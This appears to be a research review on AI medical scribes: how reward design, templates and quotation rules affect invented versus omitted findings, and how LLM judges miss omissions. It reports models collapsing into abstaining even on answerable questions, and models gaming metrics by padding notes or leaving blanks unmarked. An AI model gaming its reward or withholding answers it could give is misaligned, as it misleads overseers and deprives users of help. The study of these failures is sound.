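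Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty for wrong answers. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 80,000 logic puzzles, changing little besides L.

With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, its errors fell below 2%, and it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles for a time, then fell back to 10%. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything and didn't recover. If the reward is for truth, the untouched abdomen needs a penalty above 19, and the smallest tested penalty above that was the 20 that stopped the model answering. We can't tell from one small model on logic puzzles what penalty would make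 a scribe abstain on everything, but the result is a reason not to rely on very large penalties.

The results were less clear-cut on competition mathematics, where the team used a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model then left 34% of the problems unanswered. A penalty of 1 was a reasonable compromise, with 6.25% wrong and 87.6% correct.

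Models can react very differently to the same reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, kept the penalty for a wrong answer at 1, and varied the reward for abstaining.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Granite-3.3-2B abstained | Qwen-3-4B abstained |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 78% | 16% |
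| 0.3 | 100% | 41% |

The test set had only about 100 questions, but the differences are large. A developer couldn't safely apply a reward that worked for one model to another model without checking the omission rate.

### How a model comes to leave everything blank

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, traced the collapse into constant abstention to the mix of drafts in each group. Early in training, a model gets many questions wrong, so many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining has the positive advantage in all these groups, as in the four-draft example. Fewer groups contain both an abstention and a right answer, so the model abstains more and more, even on questions it could have learned to answer. With batches of 64 questions, the smallest size tested, the model quickly reached 100% abstention. All the drafts in a group then earned the same reward, so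 training had no further effect. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap".

Their solution, KARL, bases the reward for abstaining on the other drafts in the group. If at least one draft is right, KARL treats the question as one the model can answer, and abstaining loses 1 point, the same as a wrong answer. If no draft is right, abstaining earns 1 point. In the first stage of training, half of the questions instead use a plain reward for right answers, so that the model keeps trying to answer. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a public set of factual questions.

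| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but the prompt allowed abstention | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

KARL reduced wrong answers less than the ternary reward did, but it produced more correct ones. The difference in correct answers was larger on biomedical questions, which were not part of the training. The ternary reward cut correct answers there from 55.8% to 39.0%, while KARL raised them to 57.7% and reduced wrong answers from 43.9% to 9.5%.

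KARL's rule would make things worse in a scribe with a reward for truth. If one draft contained "soft" and the doctor's note agreed, the software would treat the field as answerable and penalise every blank. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) would have the same problem, because it similarly raises the value of abstaining when most attempted answers are wrong and lowers it when most are right. With a reward for support, no draft can be right about an unsupported field, so KARL's rule would reward every blank there.

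Che and colleagues showed that the collapse can stop a model from attempting questions it can answer. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions with a penalty for errors. On 500 easy questions, the median probability that the model would attempt an answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When they forced the model to answer those questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a comparison run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the probability stayed at 1.000, so it was the losses on hard questions that had taught the model to abstain in general.

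Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but this may not be enough to prevent the problem. Che and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model of training, the pull and the reward signal both weaken as the chance of answering approaches zero. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, did recover, but only after more than 6,000 steps.

### Why notes with many empty fields carry the same risk

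In Che and colleagues' analysis, one condition for collapse is that answering everything loses points on average. A reward for support creates this condition whenever enough of the fields are truly empty. Suppose the penalty is 1 and the model copies every supported finding correctly:

| Form | Fill every field | Leave every field blank | Fill only the supported fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 fields, 4 supported | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0 | 4 |
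| 100 fields, 5 supported | 5 − 95 = −90 | 0 | 5 |

A scribe that starts by filling in everything can raise its reward just by learning to leave everything blank. This earns it 2 of the 6 points it could gain on the shorter form and 90 of the 95 on the longer one. On a chart, the longer form's rise from −90 to 0 would look like progress, even though the omission rate had risen to 100%. The reward that best discourages invented findings therefore risks teaching the scribe to omit real ones, so the developer needs to track the rates of both invention and omission during training.

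A scribe developer has an advantage over researchers who work on factual questions. Those researchers don't know in advance which questions a model can answer, but the developer can build an answer key from the transcript that shows which fields have support, then train on equal numbers of supported and unsupported fields. With a penalty of 1, filling in every field then earns an average of 0, the same as leaving every field blank, so the general pressure to abstain disappears.

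Another option is to subtract M points for omitting a supported finding, but this also changes how sure the model has to be. If p is the probability that the transcript supports the entry, filling it in is better when

p > L / (1 + L + M)

With L = 1 and M = 3, the threshold falls from 50% to 20%, so the model would write down mumbled findings that it had probably misheard. Balancing the fields avoids this problem.

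The collapse may also be less likely in a scribe, because checking a transcript for a result is easier than judging one's own knowledge. In Li and colleagues' matched-evidence experiment, a fine-tuned model learned to abstain without losing accuracy.

The opposite failure is a model that leaves blanks too rarely for training to reward them. In Jha and colleagues' mathematics test, the Granite model initially answered "I don't know" 0.03% of the time. At that rate, only about one group of eight drafts in 400 would contain an abstention, and reinforcement learning left the rate at zero. After fine-tuning on examples in which 30% of the answers were "I don't know", and then the same kind of reinforcement learning, the model abstained on 39% of the problems. Wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, but correct answers also fell, from 46% to 35%.

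Gao and colleagues saw something similar when they used only the plain reward in KARL's first stage. The model stopped abstaining and never started again, even when the second stage would have rewarded it. The fine-tuned scribe in Fatehi and colleagues' study, which wrote no "not documented" entries in 250 notes, would probably have the same problem. Its developer would need to add training examples with marked blanks before any reward could make blanks more common.

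### Withholding answers instead of training the model to abstain

In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (October 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues question whether a model needs to learn to abstain at all. They rewarded three open models only for right answers. A separate program then estimated the model's confidence in each answer and withheld any answer whose confidence was below a threshold.

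A model can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions, so the team compared methods at the same share of questions answered. The best version of their method used a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. Its answers had an error rate averaging 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it had the lower rate in 17 of 27 comparisons. The lead is narrow, but it came without any special training to abstain.

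TruthRL does better than withholding answers from the original model, before training, because it answers more questions correctly. It is no better at choosing when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues found that, of the questions on which TruthRL abstained, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong. When a good confidence estimator chose which of the original model's answers to withhold, 84.6% of them were wrong.

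Withholding answers afterwards also lets a user adjust the model's caution by moving the threshold, without retraining. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, the share of questions it answered varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. Wei and colleagues had found a larger effect in their own test with documents, where abstentions ranged from 15.4% to 33.7% across the same three rewards. Zhang and colleagues gave their models no documents, which may explain the difference.

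Che and colleagues recommend a similar separation. In training, their model answers every question and learns to estimate how likely each answer is to be right. Software applies the threshold only when the model is in use.

For a scribe, either method would still have to estimate whether the transcript supports an entry, rather than whether the entry is true. An estimator of truth would justifiably be about 95% confident in "abdomen soft". For the scribe to leave that entry blank when the transcript doesn't support it, the vendor would have to train the estimator on examples labelled by whether the transcript supports them.

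### A reward based on the claims in a note

TruthRL, Reinforced Hesitation, KARL and the withholding method concern questions with one checkable answer. Nobody appears to have tested them on individual fields of a clinical note. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward with only three levels works poorly for longer text, because a long document can be partly right.

The closest test on clinical notes is the October 2025 study by Jhaveri and colleagues, who work at Oracle Health. GPT-4o first lists the claims in a conversation between doctor and patient. Llama-3.1-8B then writes three notes on the conversation, and GPT-4o checks the claims in each. The reward combines the note's precision, which falls with each invention, and its recall, which falls with each omission:

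reward = 10 × 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Each note's advantage is its reward minus the average of the three, without dividing by the standard deviation. The answer key comes from the conversation, so notes are rewarded for being supported by what was said in it.

| Test set | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test set | Note's claims without support | 15.6% | 10.1% |
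| Main test set | Conversation's claims missing from the note | 35.4% | 30.8% |
| ACI-Bench, not used in training | Note's claims without support | 11.4% | 9.2% |
| ACI-Bench, not used in training | Conversation's claims missing from the note | 34.8% | 30.4% |

Inventions and omissions both decreased on both test sets, so the model did not reduce inventions simply by omitting more. The reward also discourages leaving everything blank, since an empty note has a recall of 0 and earns nothing. In some runs, Jhaveri and colleagues set the reward to zero for any note whose combined score was below 6 out of 10. A note with perfect precision that covered only 42% of the conversation would fall below that limit. These runs reached similar results in two passes through the data instead of three.

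The measured gains may be somewhat too high, because GPT-4o produced both the training reward and the main test results, using the same scoring method. GPT-5 separately compared notes written before and after training. It counted fewer inventions and omissions in the later notes and more often picked them as more complete, but showed almost no preference on factual accuracy.

The pressure against a single invented claim is weak. Suppose the conversation has 60 claims and the note has 50, of which 45 have support. The note covers 42 of the conversation's claims.

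| Change to the note | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 7.88 |
| Add an unsupported "abdomen soft" | 7.81 |
| Add one more supported claim that covers another part of the conversation | 7.99 |
| Add both | 7.92 |

The invention lowers the reward by 0.07 and the real finding raises it by 0.11, which is like a penalty L of about 0.6. That is enough to make a blank score better than an invention when the transcript has no abdominal result. But a draft with both additions scores higher than the unchanged note, so training makes all of its words more probable, including "abdomen soft". Over many drafts, training should still make the invention less probable, but more slowly than if each field had its own reward.

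*Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes another weakness of scoring a whole text by its error rate. A model can lower its measured hallucination rate by adding many true but unimportant statements, without correcting any errors. These additions can also raise precision. Jhaveri and colleagues' model doesn't seem to have done this, since GPT-5 also preferred the trained model's notes for brevity.

If GPT-4o counts a marked blank as an unsupported claim, the blank lowers the reward by the same 0.07 as an invented entry, and the model being trained would learn to leave fields empty without marking them. A developer could prevent this by scoring marked blanks separately and rewarding them when the transcript has no result for that field.

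The number of omissions GPT-5 counted fell most in the history and the plan. Jhaveri and colleagues give no separate rate for invented examination findings, so these could have decreased, stayed as common or increased while the overall share of unsupported claims fell.

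## Designing the drafting step so that a blank is possible

A hospital that buys an AI scribe usually can't retrain the model, but it can often edit the template, and the vendor can change the steps between transcript and note. Either change can make it easier for the software to leave a blank, or for the clinician to fill one in truthfully.

### Settings that insert a normal examination

The easiest change is to remove any instruction to invent findings. Dragon Copilot, Microsoft's scribe, lets clinicians write their own templates, and Microsoft's *How to edit default customizable templates* gives examples. In one, the line for general appearance ends with "if not mentioned put 'Normal.'" The line for vital signs uses "Within normal limits" in the same way, so the sore-throat patient's note would list normal vital signs even if nobody had measured them. Another instruction, "empty section",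 makes the software insert the clinician's standard text for body systems that the recording never mentions. Microsoft's *How to edit a customizable template* repeats the "Normal" example.

Other vendors offer similar settings. In an example from DentiAI's *Structured Notes*, a dental scribe enters "None observed" for anaesthesia complications if nobody discussed them, and highlights the entry in blue for review. DrChrono, a medical-records company, recommends physical-examination templates with normal findings already filled in, so that the clinician updates only what has changed. Scribenote's *Custom Objective Defaults* describes a setting in a veterinary scribe that replaces "Not mentioned" with a phrase the user chooses. If that phrase is a normal finding, the scribe records an invented finding where it would otherwise have marked a blank.

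These defaults may often be true, since a vet who examines every animal the same way can reasonably choose a standard phrase. But the phrase appears whether or not the vet did the examination that day, so an auditor who finds "abdomen soft" in a draft should check the template before blaming the model. The guides show what the products allow, but we don't know how many clinicians use the settings.

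Microsoft's guide also gives the opposite instruction, to delete a row if nobody mentions its subject. This prevents the invention, but the note doesn't show that anything was left out. Because the instructions are in ordinary English, a clinician could presumably write "if not mentioned put 'Not documented'" instead.

### Fields with three values

A form can also allow a blank by offering "not documented" alongside "yes" and "no". In the tests of forms, some models did not use that option, and a model that does use it still has to distinguish a negative finding from one the source doesn't mention.

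*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (Murin, 2026) tested how consistently models make that distinction. The models used hospital discharge summaries to fill in a form with 17 three-valued fields, such as whether the patient had been in shock. The correct entry was "no" if the summary explicitly ruled out shock and "not documented" if it didn't mention shock. A scribe faces the same choice between "clear" and "not documented".

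Murin wrote three prompts for the same form. One described the task in prose, one told the model to quote the relevant passages before answering, and one was a questionnaire with a narrow question for each field. On 6,500 summaries, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave 24,523 conflicting answers across the three prompts.

| Conflicting answers | Share of conflicts |
|---|---|
| "No" and "not documented" | 68.6% |
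| "Yes" and "not documented" | 29.4% |
| "Yes" and "no" | 1.9% |

The prompts rarely led to opposite findings. Most of the conflict was over whether the summary had ruled something out or just not mentioned it.

Murin then ran 1,500 of the summaries through the full-size GPT-5.4. The larger model was no more consistent across prompts than the small one, with a median kappa of 0.68 against 0.69. When Murin merged "no" with "not documented", kappa rose to 0.91 for the larger model and 0.81 for the small one, so the larger model was more consistent only about whether a finding was present. Changing the model had more effect than changing the prompt. Given the same prompt, the two models agreed at a kappa of only 0.32 to 0.43. A hospital that has tested its three-valued template should therefore test it again whenever the vendor changes the model.

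The questionnaire prompt was the most likely to produce a normal finding when nothing was documented. In a separate mental status field, it often produced "intact" where the quote-first prompt produced "not documented". It also tended to produce "no" for cognitive impairment where the other prompts left a blank. An automated rewrite of the questionnaire cut the conflicts it targeted from 547 to 75, so rewording can help, but the mental status problem remained.

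Murin had no answer key, so the study could measure how stable the answers were but not whether they were right. It also used finished summaries, which are tidier than transcripts. Murin suggests using a separate field to record whether a finding was documented. For the abdomen, the model would first answer whether the transcript contains an abdominal examination result, and would enter the result only if it does. Nobody has tested whether this works better, and it would double the number of fields.

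### Extracting facts before writing

Another approach is to list the facts from the visit first, then write the note from that list. If the list has no facts about the abdomen, the model has nothing to put in the abdomen field. *FactsR* (Hansen, Krogsbøll and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial version sold by Corti, which employs all of the paper's authors.

1. During the visit, the software divides the transcript into overlapping stretches.
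2. For each stretch, a model drafts new facts, taking into account the facts already on the list.
3. A second model checks each draft fact against the transcript. If the fact fails, a third model rewrites it and the check runs again, up to a fixed number of times. A fact that never passes stays off the list.
4. The clinician can look at the list during the visit and add or remove facts.
5. After the visit, another model writes the note from the list and a template, without the transcript.

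The last step doesn't guarantee a blank. If the template contains the heading "Abdomen", the model can still write "soft" under it because it learned that pattern in training. A developer could prevent this with ordinary code that prints "not documented" for any field with no supporting fact, instead of having the model fill it. The published algorithm has no such rule.

Hansen and colleagues tested the method on the 57 PriMock57 consultations. They simulated the clinician's edits by removing facts from the list that were not in the physician's note, then adding facts from the note that were not on the list. Completeness is the share of the physician's note that the AI note covers, and conciseness is the share of the AI note that the physician's note also contains. Groundedness is the share of statements that match something in the transcript.

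| How the note was written | Completeness | Conciseness | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight from the transcript | 80.2% | 85.1% | 97.1% |
| From the facts | 81.4% | 87.8% | 92.2% |
| From the facts, after simulated removals | 82.1% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| From the facts, after simulated removals and additions | 93.1% | 94.8% | 91.4% |
| By the physician | 100% | 100% | 92.2% |

Without any edits, completeness and conciseness rose slightly, but the share of statements without a match in the transcript rose from 2.9% to 7.8%. Hansen and colleagues point out that the physicians' notes were no better grounded, and that some of the mismatches are errors by the matching model. Even so, the method they call safer in the paper's subtitle did worse than writing the note in one step on the measure closest to invented findings. The gains after the simulated edits are partly circular, because the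 edits came from the same physician's note that was used to score the result.

In Asgari and colleagues' experiments, too, the model produced far more hallucinations when it listed facts first than when it was given a structured prompt. This may be because a short fact loses its context. For example, "Red rash on the arm" doesn't show whether the doctor saw the rash or the patient described it by telephone.

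Keeping the evidence attached to each fact may help. *ASCRIBE* (Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for Thai consultations in which the model first lists each fact with a short supporting passage and a rating of its clinical importance. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote more complete and better-supported notes this way than when they reasoned freely first. Completeness was up to 10.3 points higher than with a standard prompt. However, the model still has the whole transcript when it writes the note, so it can add statements that are not on its list.

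*JYVA at BeTraC* (2026) describes a simpler variant that queries the recording separately for each section of the note. Its developers think this probably keeps the note closer to the conversation.

### Whether extended reasoning helps

Many recent models can reason at length before they answer. *When Reasoning Hurts* (Faisal, 2026) had three models write notes for 326 conversations, 250 of them synthetic, with this reasoning switched on and off. It scored the notes by averaging seven measures of similarity to a reference note.

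| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.515 | 0.454 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.506 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.498 | 0.494 |

Reasoning clearly lowered GPT-5.4's score but made little difference to the other two models. Two LLM judges, given the conversations as well as the notes, scored GPT-5.4's notes 0.8 and 1.1 points lower on a five-point scale when reasoning was on.

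Faisal's study doesn't show whether reasoning led to more invented examinations, because it has no separate scores for each section. Both kinds of score also depended on a reference note, so a correct blank could have lowered a model's score. Barali and Paudel provide more direct evidence. They found that reasoning made one model pad its lists more often, though they tested this on business and medical documents with too few items. Neither study supports relying on reasoning to produce blanks.

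### Requiring a quotation for every examination line

A stricter rule is to require a quotation from the transcript for each examination line and delete any line without one. The prompt in *AegisVox* (2026) requires the model to attach an exact copy of a source passage to every item in the note, and forbids it from inferring an examination that the transcript doesn't mention. Because the copy is exact, ordinary code can search the transcript for it.

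Fatehi and colleagues used a similar rule for the plan, requiring every item to be traceable to a specific statement in the conversation. Their prompt classed stock phrases such as "follow-up in N weeks" as fabrications unless somebody had discussed them. A developer could write the same rule for stock examination findings such as "abdomen soft".

Applied to the sore-throat visit, the rule would have these effects:

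| Line in the draft | Supporting quotation | Effect of the rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonsils enlarged and red, no pus | "Your tonsils are swollen and red, but I can't see any pus." | Kept | The doctor looked |
| Lungs clear | None | Deleted | The doctor listened and said nothing |
| Abdomen soft | None | Deleted | The doctor did not touch it |

The rule removes the invented abdominal examination, but also the true result of the lung examination. No rule based on the transcript can avoid this. Replacing each unsupported entry with "not documented", instead of deleting the line, prevents the same inventions and shows the doctor which lines to check during review.

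A quotation can also be genuine but irrelevant. A model could support "abdomen soft" with the patient's remark that their stomach doesn't hurt, and code that only checks whether the quoted words were said would accept it. The same check would have accepted about half of the padding in Barali and Paudel's experiment.

The rule must therefore also require that the clinician is the speaker and that the words give a result. Code can check the speaker if the transcript labels speakers correctly. Checking for a result requires a person or an LLM judge, and Fox and colleagues found that LLM judges are better at confirming what a note contains than at noticing what it lacks.

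The best available evidence for the rule is indirect. Murin's quote-first prompt left mental status blank more often than the questionnaire did, but the two prompts also differed in other ways. Quotation rules also do nothing about omissions. Hossain and colleagues describe the same limitation in earlier methods for revising drafts, which correct or remove unsupported text but have no signal for what is missing.

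### Saying findings aloud

The remaining option is to get more findings into the source. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (Cohen, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon, estimates how much is missing from the source. It compares AI drafts of 3,000 real primary-care visits with the clinicians' notes and uses a language model to assign a cause to each missing fact.

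| Why the draft lacked the fact | Share |
|---|---|
| It was only in the patient's record | 32.9% |
| It was an examination finding or vital sign that nobody said aloud | 32.0% |
| It was in the transcript but the model left it out | 14.9% |
| The speakers only implied it | 11.2% |
| Other causes | 9.0% |

Nobody checked these categories by hand. The 32.0% may also include examinations that never took place, because the clinicians' notes were used as the correct answers.

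If the doctor in the sore-throat visit had said "your lungs sound clear", every method in this section could have kept the finding. Dina Capalongo, a primary-care doctor in Pennsylvania, told KFF Health News that she now describes aloud what she is doing and finding as she examines patients. When she listens to the artery in a patient's neck, she might mention that she hears no murmur. She said patients find this interesting. Genevieve Melton-Meaux, the surgeon who considers such commentary insensitive during some examinations, records those findings after the visit instead. The scribe vendor Empathia's guide, *How to Capture Physical Exams (PE)*, describes both methods, along with a command that inserts "normal heart and lungs".

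Speaking also makes the remaining blanks more informative. Suppose, for illustration, that a doctor listens to the lungs in 60 of 100 visits.

| Lung examinations described aloud | Transcripts with no lung result | Of those, visits in which the doctor did listen |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 60 | 70 | 30 (43%) |
| 57 of 60 | 43 | 3 (7%) |

A reader who knows that the doctor nearly always describes examinations aloud can take "not documented" as a strong hint that nobody did the examination. The software still shouldn't write "not examined", because that would be false in three of those visits.

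Some products discourage vets from saying which body parts they examined. Scribenote tells vets that a remark such as "looks good" is enough to trigger their default phrases. This is quicker, but the recording then doesn't show which parts the vet examined.

### Scribes with cameras

A camera can capture things that nobody mentions. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a study of simulated medication histories, pharmacists recorded the interviews with camera glasses, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro filled in 2,160 items from the recordings. Video nearly eliminated omissions, but wrong entries fell only from 52 to 36, a difference that could be due to chance.

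With sound alone, the model usually marked an item as missing when it lacked the information, which is encouraging. It left 358 blanks and made only 52 wrong entries. But it could still enter a default when it had the evidence. Even with video, it recorded one patient's prawn allergy as "nil known".

The researchers had refined the prompt using video, so the comparison may be unfair to the audio-only condition. They also made sure the medicine packages were always present, with new labels and mostly good lighting.

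A camera would help less with a physical examination, which the study didn't test. Video can show the strength printed on a medicine box, but not what a doctor heard through a stethoscope. In the sore-throat visit, video could show that the doctor examined the lungs and not the abdomen. If the camera had a clear view throughout, the software could then write "examined, result not documented" for the lungs and "not examined" for the abdomen, a distinction it can't make from sound alone. The doctor would still have to supply the lung result. Filming an undressed patient also raises privacy problems that filming a box of tablets does not.

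### Asking the clinician to fill the blank

Cohen and colleagues tested software that asks for missing information. After drafting a note, it asks one question of up to 20 words, receives an answer of up to five words, and updates the note. It repeats this until it reaches a set limit or has nothing useful to ask. In the test, a language model with access to the transcript and the clinician's note answered the questions instead of a clinician, so the results show what the software could achieve with a well-informed and willing clinician.

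On the real visits, the draft notes covered 46.9% of the facts in the clinicians' notes. Allowing one question raised coverage to 48.2%, and allowing five raised it to 48.8%. The team's own audit found that unspoken examination findings and vital signs accounted for about 17 percentage points of the missing facts, so the questions recovered few of them.

The software asked only about a third of the questions it could have asked, and its instructions may be part of the reason. They told the model to stop if the draft already covered the transcript adequately and no question would meaningfully improve it. A draft can cover the whole transcript and still lack the lung examination that was done in silence.

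Marked blanks would be a better trigger for questions, because each one identifies a field to ask about. A clinical scribe the team interviewed gave "What was heard on lung auscultation?" as an example of a real query to a doctor. That wording assumes somebody listened. A safer question would offer "not examined" as an answer, since doctors who habitually record a normal examination might otherwise confirm one they never performed. The simulated answers can't show how often this would happen. The note score counted only missing facts, so an invented finding would not have lowered it.

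About 9% of the software's questions made the output worse, across note-writing and a second task, assigning diagnosis codes. Often the software asked about something already settled, or rewrote the draft after an answer that added nothing. Letting each answer change only its own field should prevent much of this damage.

### Gaps in AI-written police reports

Draft One, a product from the police-equipment company Axon, writes police reports from body-camera audio and already puts marked blanks in its drafts. Fortune (2024) reported that Axon had also tried to summarise the video but found that the technology wasn't ready. The software can therefore miss what officers see or do without speaking, which is the same problem doctors face. The COPS Office, part of the US Justice Department, notes that agencies encourage officers to narrate events as they happen.

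According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the software writes a bracketed "INSERT" statement where the recording lacks necessary information. An officer who tries to submit a report that still contains one gets an error message. Before it writes the draft, the software can also suggest missing details for the officer to add, which is similar to Cohen and colleagues' questions but happens earlier.

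A sample report in Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* describes a traffic stop that ended in a warning, and it contains seven gaps. One is for how the officer measured the driver's speed, which is the basis for the stop. Others are for things that may never have happened, such as final safety advice to the driver. A medical note with a separate blank for every unexamined body part could be just as tiresome. A scribe could instead list the less relevant parts on one line, such as "Ears, abdomen, skin: not documented".

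The error message requires the officer to deal with each gap but can't ensure that the officer fills it truthfully. EFF (2025), a digital-rights group that investigated Draft One, noted that officers can quickly delete the placeholders. It also found that a software bug had let officers bypass the product's review safeguards at least three times. The ACLU (2024), a civil-liberties group, also called the gaps a "purported" safeguard.

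In Axon's own study, outside experts rated 59 reports written with Draft One and 59 written without it. Completeness averaged 3.83 out of 5 with Draft One and 3.73 without it, which was not a significant difference. The experts rated finished reports, so the study doesn't show how many gaps officers had filled, deleted or guessed at.

An AI scribe could prevent clinicians from deleting a blank by requiring them to replace it with a finding or with "not examined" or "not documented." To find out what clinicians do with the blanks, a hospital would also need to keep the original drafts. Draft One, Axon's tool for writing police reports, didn't keep its drafts when EFF investigated. Axon's 2026 guide describes a setting that keeps them, but the setting is off by default.

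## Whether clinicians and AI judges notice an invented or omitted finding

A clinician reviews each draft before signing it, and some vendors also have an LLM judge check it against the transcript. In tests, LLM judges usually detect false statements in a note but often miss omissions. Physicians appear to miss both kinds of error at similar rates.

### Notes with one planted error

In their August 2026 study of LLM judges, Fox and colleagues corrected notes against the facts in each transcript, then made copies with one error each. In some they removed a fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. In others they added a false statement or altered a true one.

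A panel of models rejected 55 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. The team discarded the failures and kept 500 pairs, each containing a flawed note and its clean version. The main tests used 495 of these pairs, 293 with a removed fact and 202 with added or altered content.

The eight judge designs all used the same GPT model and differed in three ways:

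- The prompt told the judge to check only that the transcript supported the note, or also to check that nothing important was missing.
- The judge answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10.
- The researchers asked once, or asked eight times and combined the answers.

The first two columns of results below show how often the judge rated the flawed note worse than its clean version. A tie counts as half, so guessing would give 50%. A hospital has no clean version to compare with, so the last two columns show how often the judge flagged a note when shown that note alone.

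| Judge design | Added or altered content | Removed fact | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no, once | 87.5% | 50.0% | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only, yes/no, eight times | 90.4% | 50.9% | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only, score, once | 91.1% | 54.9% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only, score, eight times | 94.4% | 58.2% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and omissions, yes/no, once | 79.2% | 53.9% | 40.3% | 31.8% |
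| Support and omissions, yes/no, eight times | 86.9% | 59.1% | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and omissions, score, once | 89.5% | 58.5% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and omissions, score, eight times | 93.9% | 63.4% | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The best result for removed facts, 63.4%, includes many ties. The judge with that result scored the flawed note lower in only 43% of pairs and scored both notes the same in 41%.

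Telling a judge to look for omissions mostly made it flag more notes of every kind. The yes/no judges given that instruction flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but also nearly a third of the clean ones. None of the eight designs reliably caught omissions at a false-alarm rate a hospital could tolerate.

Changing the wording of the prompt did little. The researchers' company uses a judge whose prompt states that omissions are not errors. Deleting that statement lowered the share of notes with omissions that the judge flagged from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an explicit instruction to report important omissions raised the share to 25.6%, but the judge also flagged 12.1% of clean notes. Letting a plain judge reason at length helped more, raising its score on removed facts from 57% to 67% in a smaller test. Its score on added and altered content also rose, so the gap between the two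 scores remained.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with one of the same prompts, flagging about 20% of notes with an omission and 2% of clean notes. But it flagged 91% of notes with added or altered content, so it too caught omissions far less often.

Fox and colleagues planted the two kinds of error at different times and partly by different methods, which may explain some of the difference. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the gap widened slightly when they counted only the omissions planted with the newer method.

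### Why a missing fact gives a judge nothing to check

A judge can check a penicillin allergy listed in a note by searching the transcript for penicillin. If the note leaves the allergy out, nothing in it prompts the judge to look. To notice the omission, the judge would first have to work out everything the note should contain, and asking it "is anything missing?" doesn't make it do that.

The same weakness appears in much simpler tasks. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. They gave 14 models the original and the shortened version and asked which lines were missing. An ordinary program could do this perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 71.2%, and GPT-4o averaged 42.0%.

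The models were far better at finding insertions than omissions. When the researchers added lines from *Harry Potter* to the poems, all three models scored about 99.5%, but they scored between 30% and 74% at finding missing lines of poetry. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a line from a novel is easier to spot in a poem than an invented "abdomen soft" is in a medical note. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so a single omitted finding in a long note may be especially hard for them to detect.

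Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to draw on earlier text. Attention looks up tokens, and a deleted line leaves no token to look up. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had removed something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5% to 52.1%. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since marking each gap would make the task easier for any reader.

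All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores may understate what current models can do. Later studies of other tasks still find an imbalance. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models review answer keys, which list every acceptable answer to a question. The models noticed a wrongly included answer six to seven times as often as a missing one. After allowing for false alarms on correct keys, the researchers found clear evidence that the models could detect extra answers, but not that they could detect missing ones.

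A related problem is that models are usually worse at listing all the members of a set than at judging whether each candidate belongs. Chen and colleagues also found that letting GPT-5.1 reason first almost eliminated this difference when a short rule defined the set, such as words with more than eight letters. No such rule defines what belongs in a medical note. In news previews, *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) found that reasoning helped models notice more misleading omissions but also produced more false alarms.

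### Listing the transcript's facts first

A judge does better if it has a list of specific facts to look for. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline that works in four steps:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second model removes unsupported and duplicate facts, then grades the importance of the rest.
3. A judge checks whether the note contains each fact, and the second model looks again at any fact the judge couldn't find.
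4. Software flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

For the sore-throat visit, the list would include the swollen red tonsils. The judge would then answer a narrow question about the tonsils instead of a general one about completeness.

Asking the judge about each fact separately improved its score more than giving it the list did. On a held-out set of notes, a plain judge scored 57.0% on removed facts. Giving it the list but still asking for one overall score raised this to 63.4%, and asking for a separate answer about each fact, in a simpler version of the pipeline, raised it to 78.6%.

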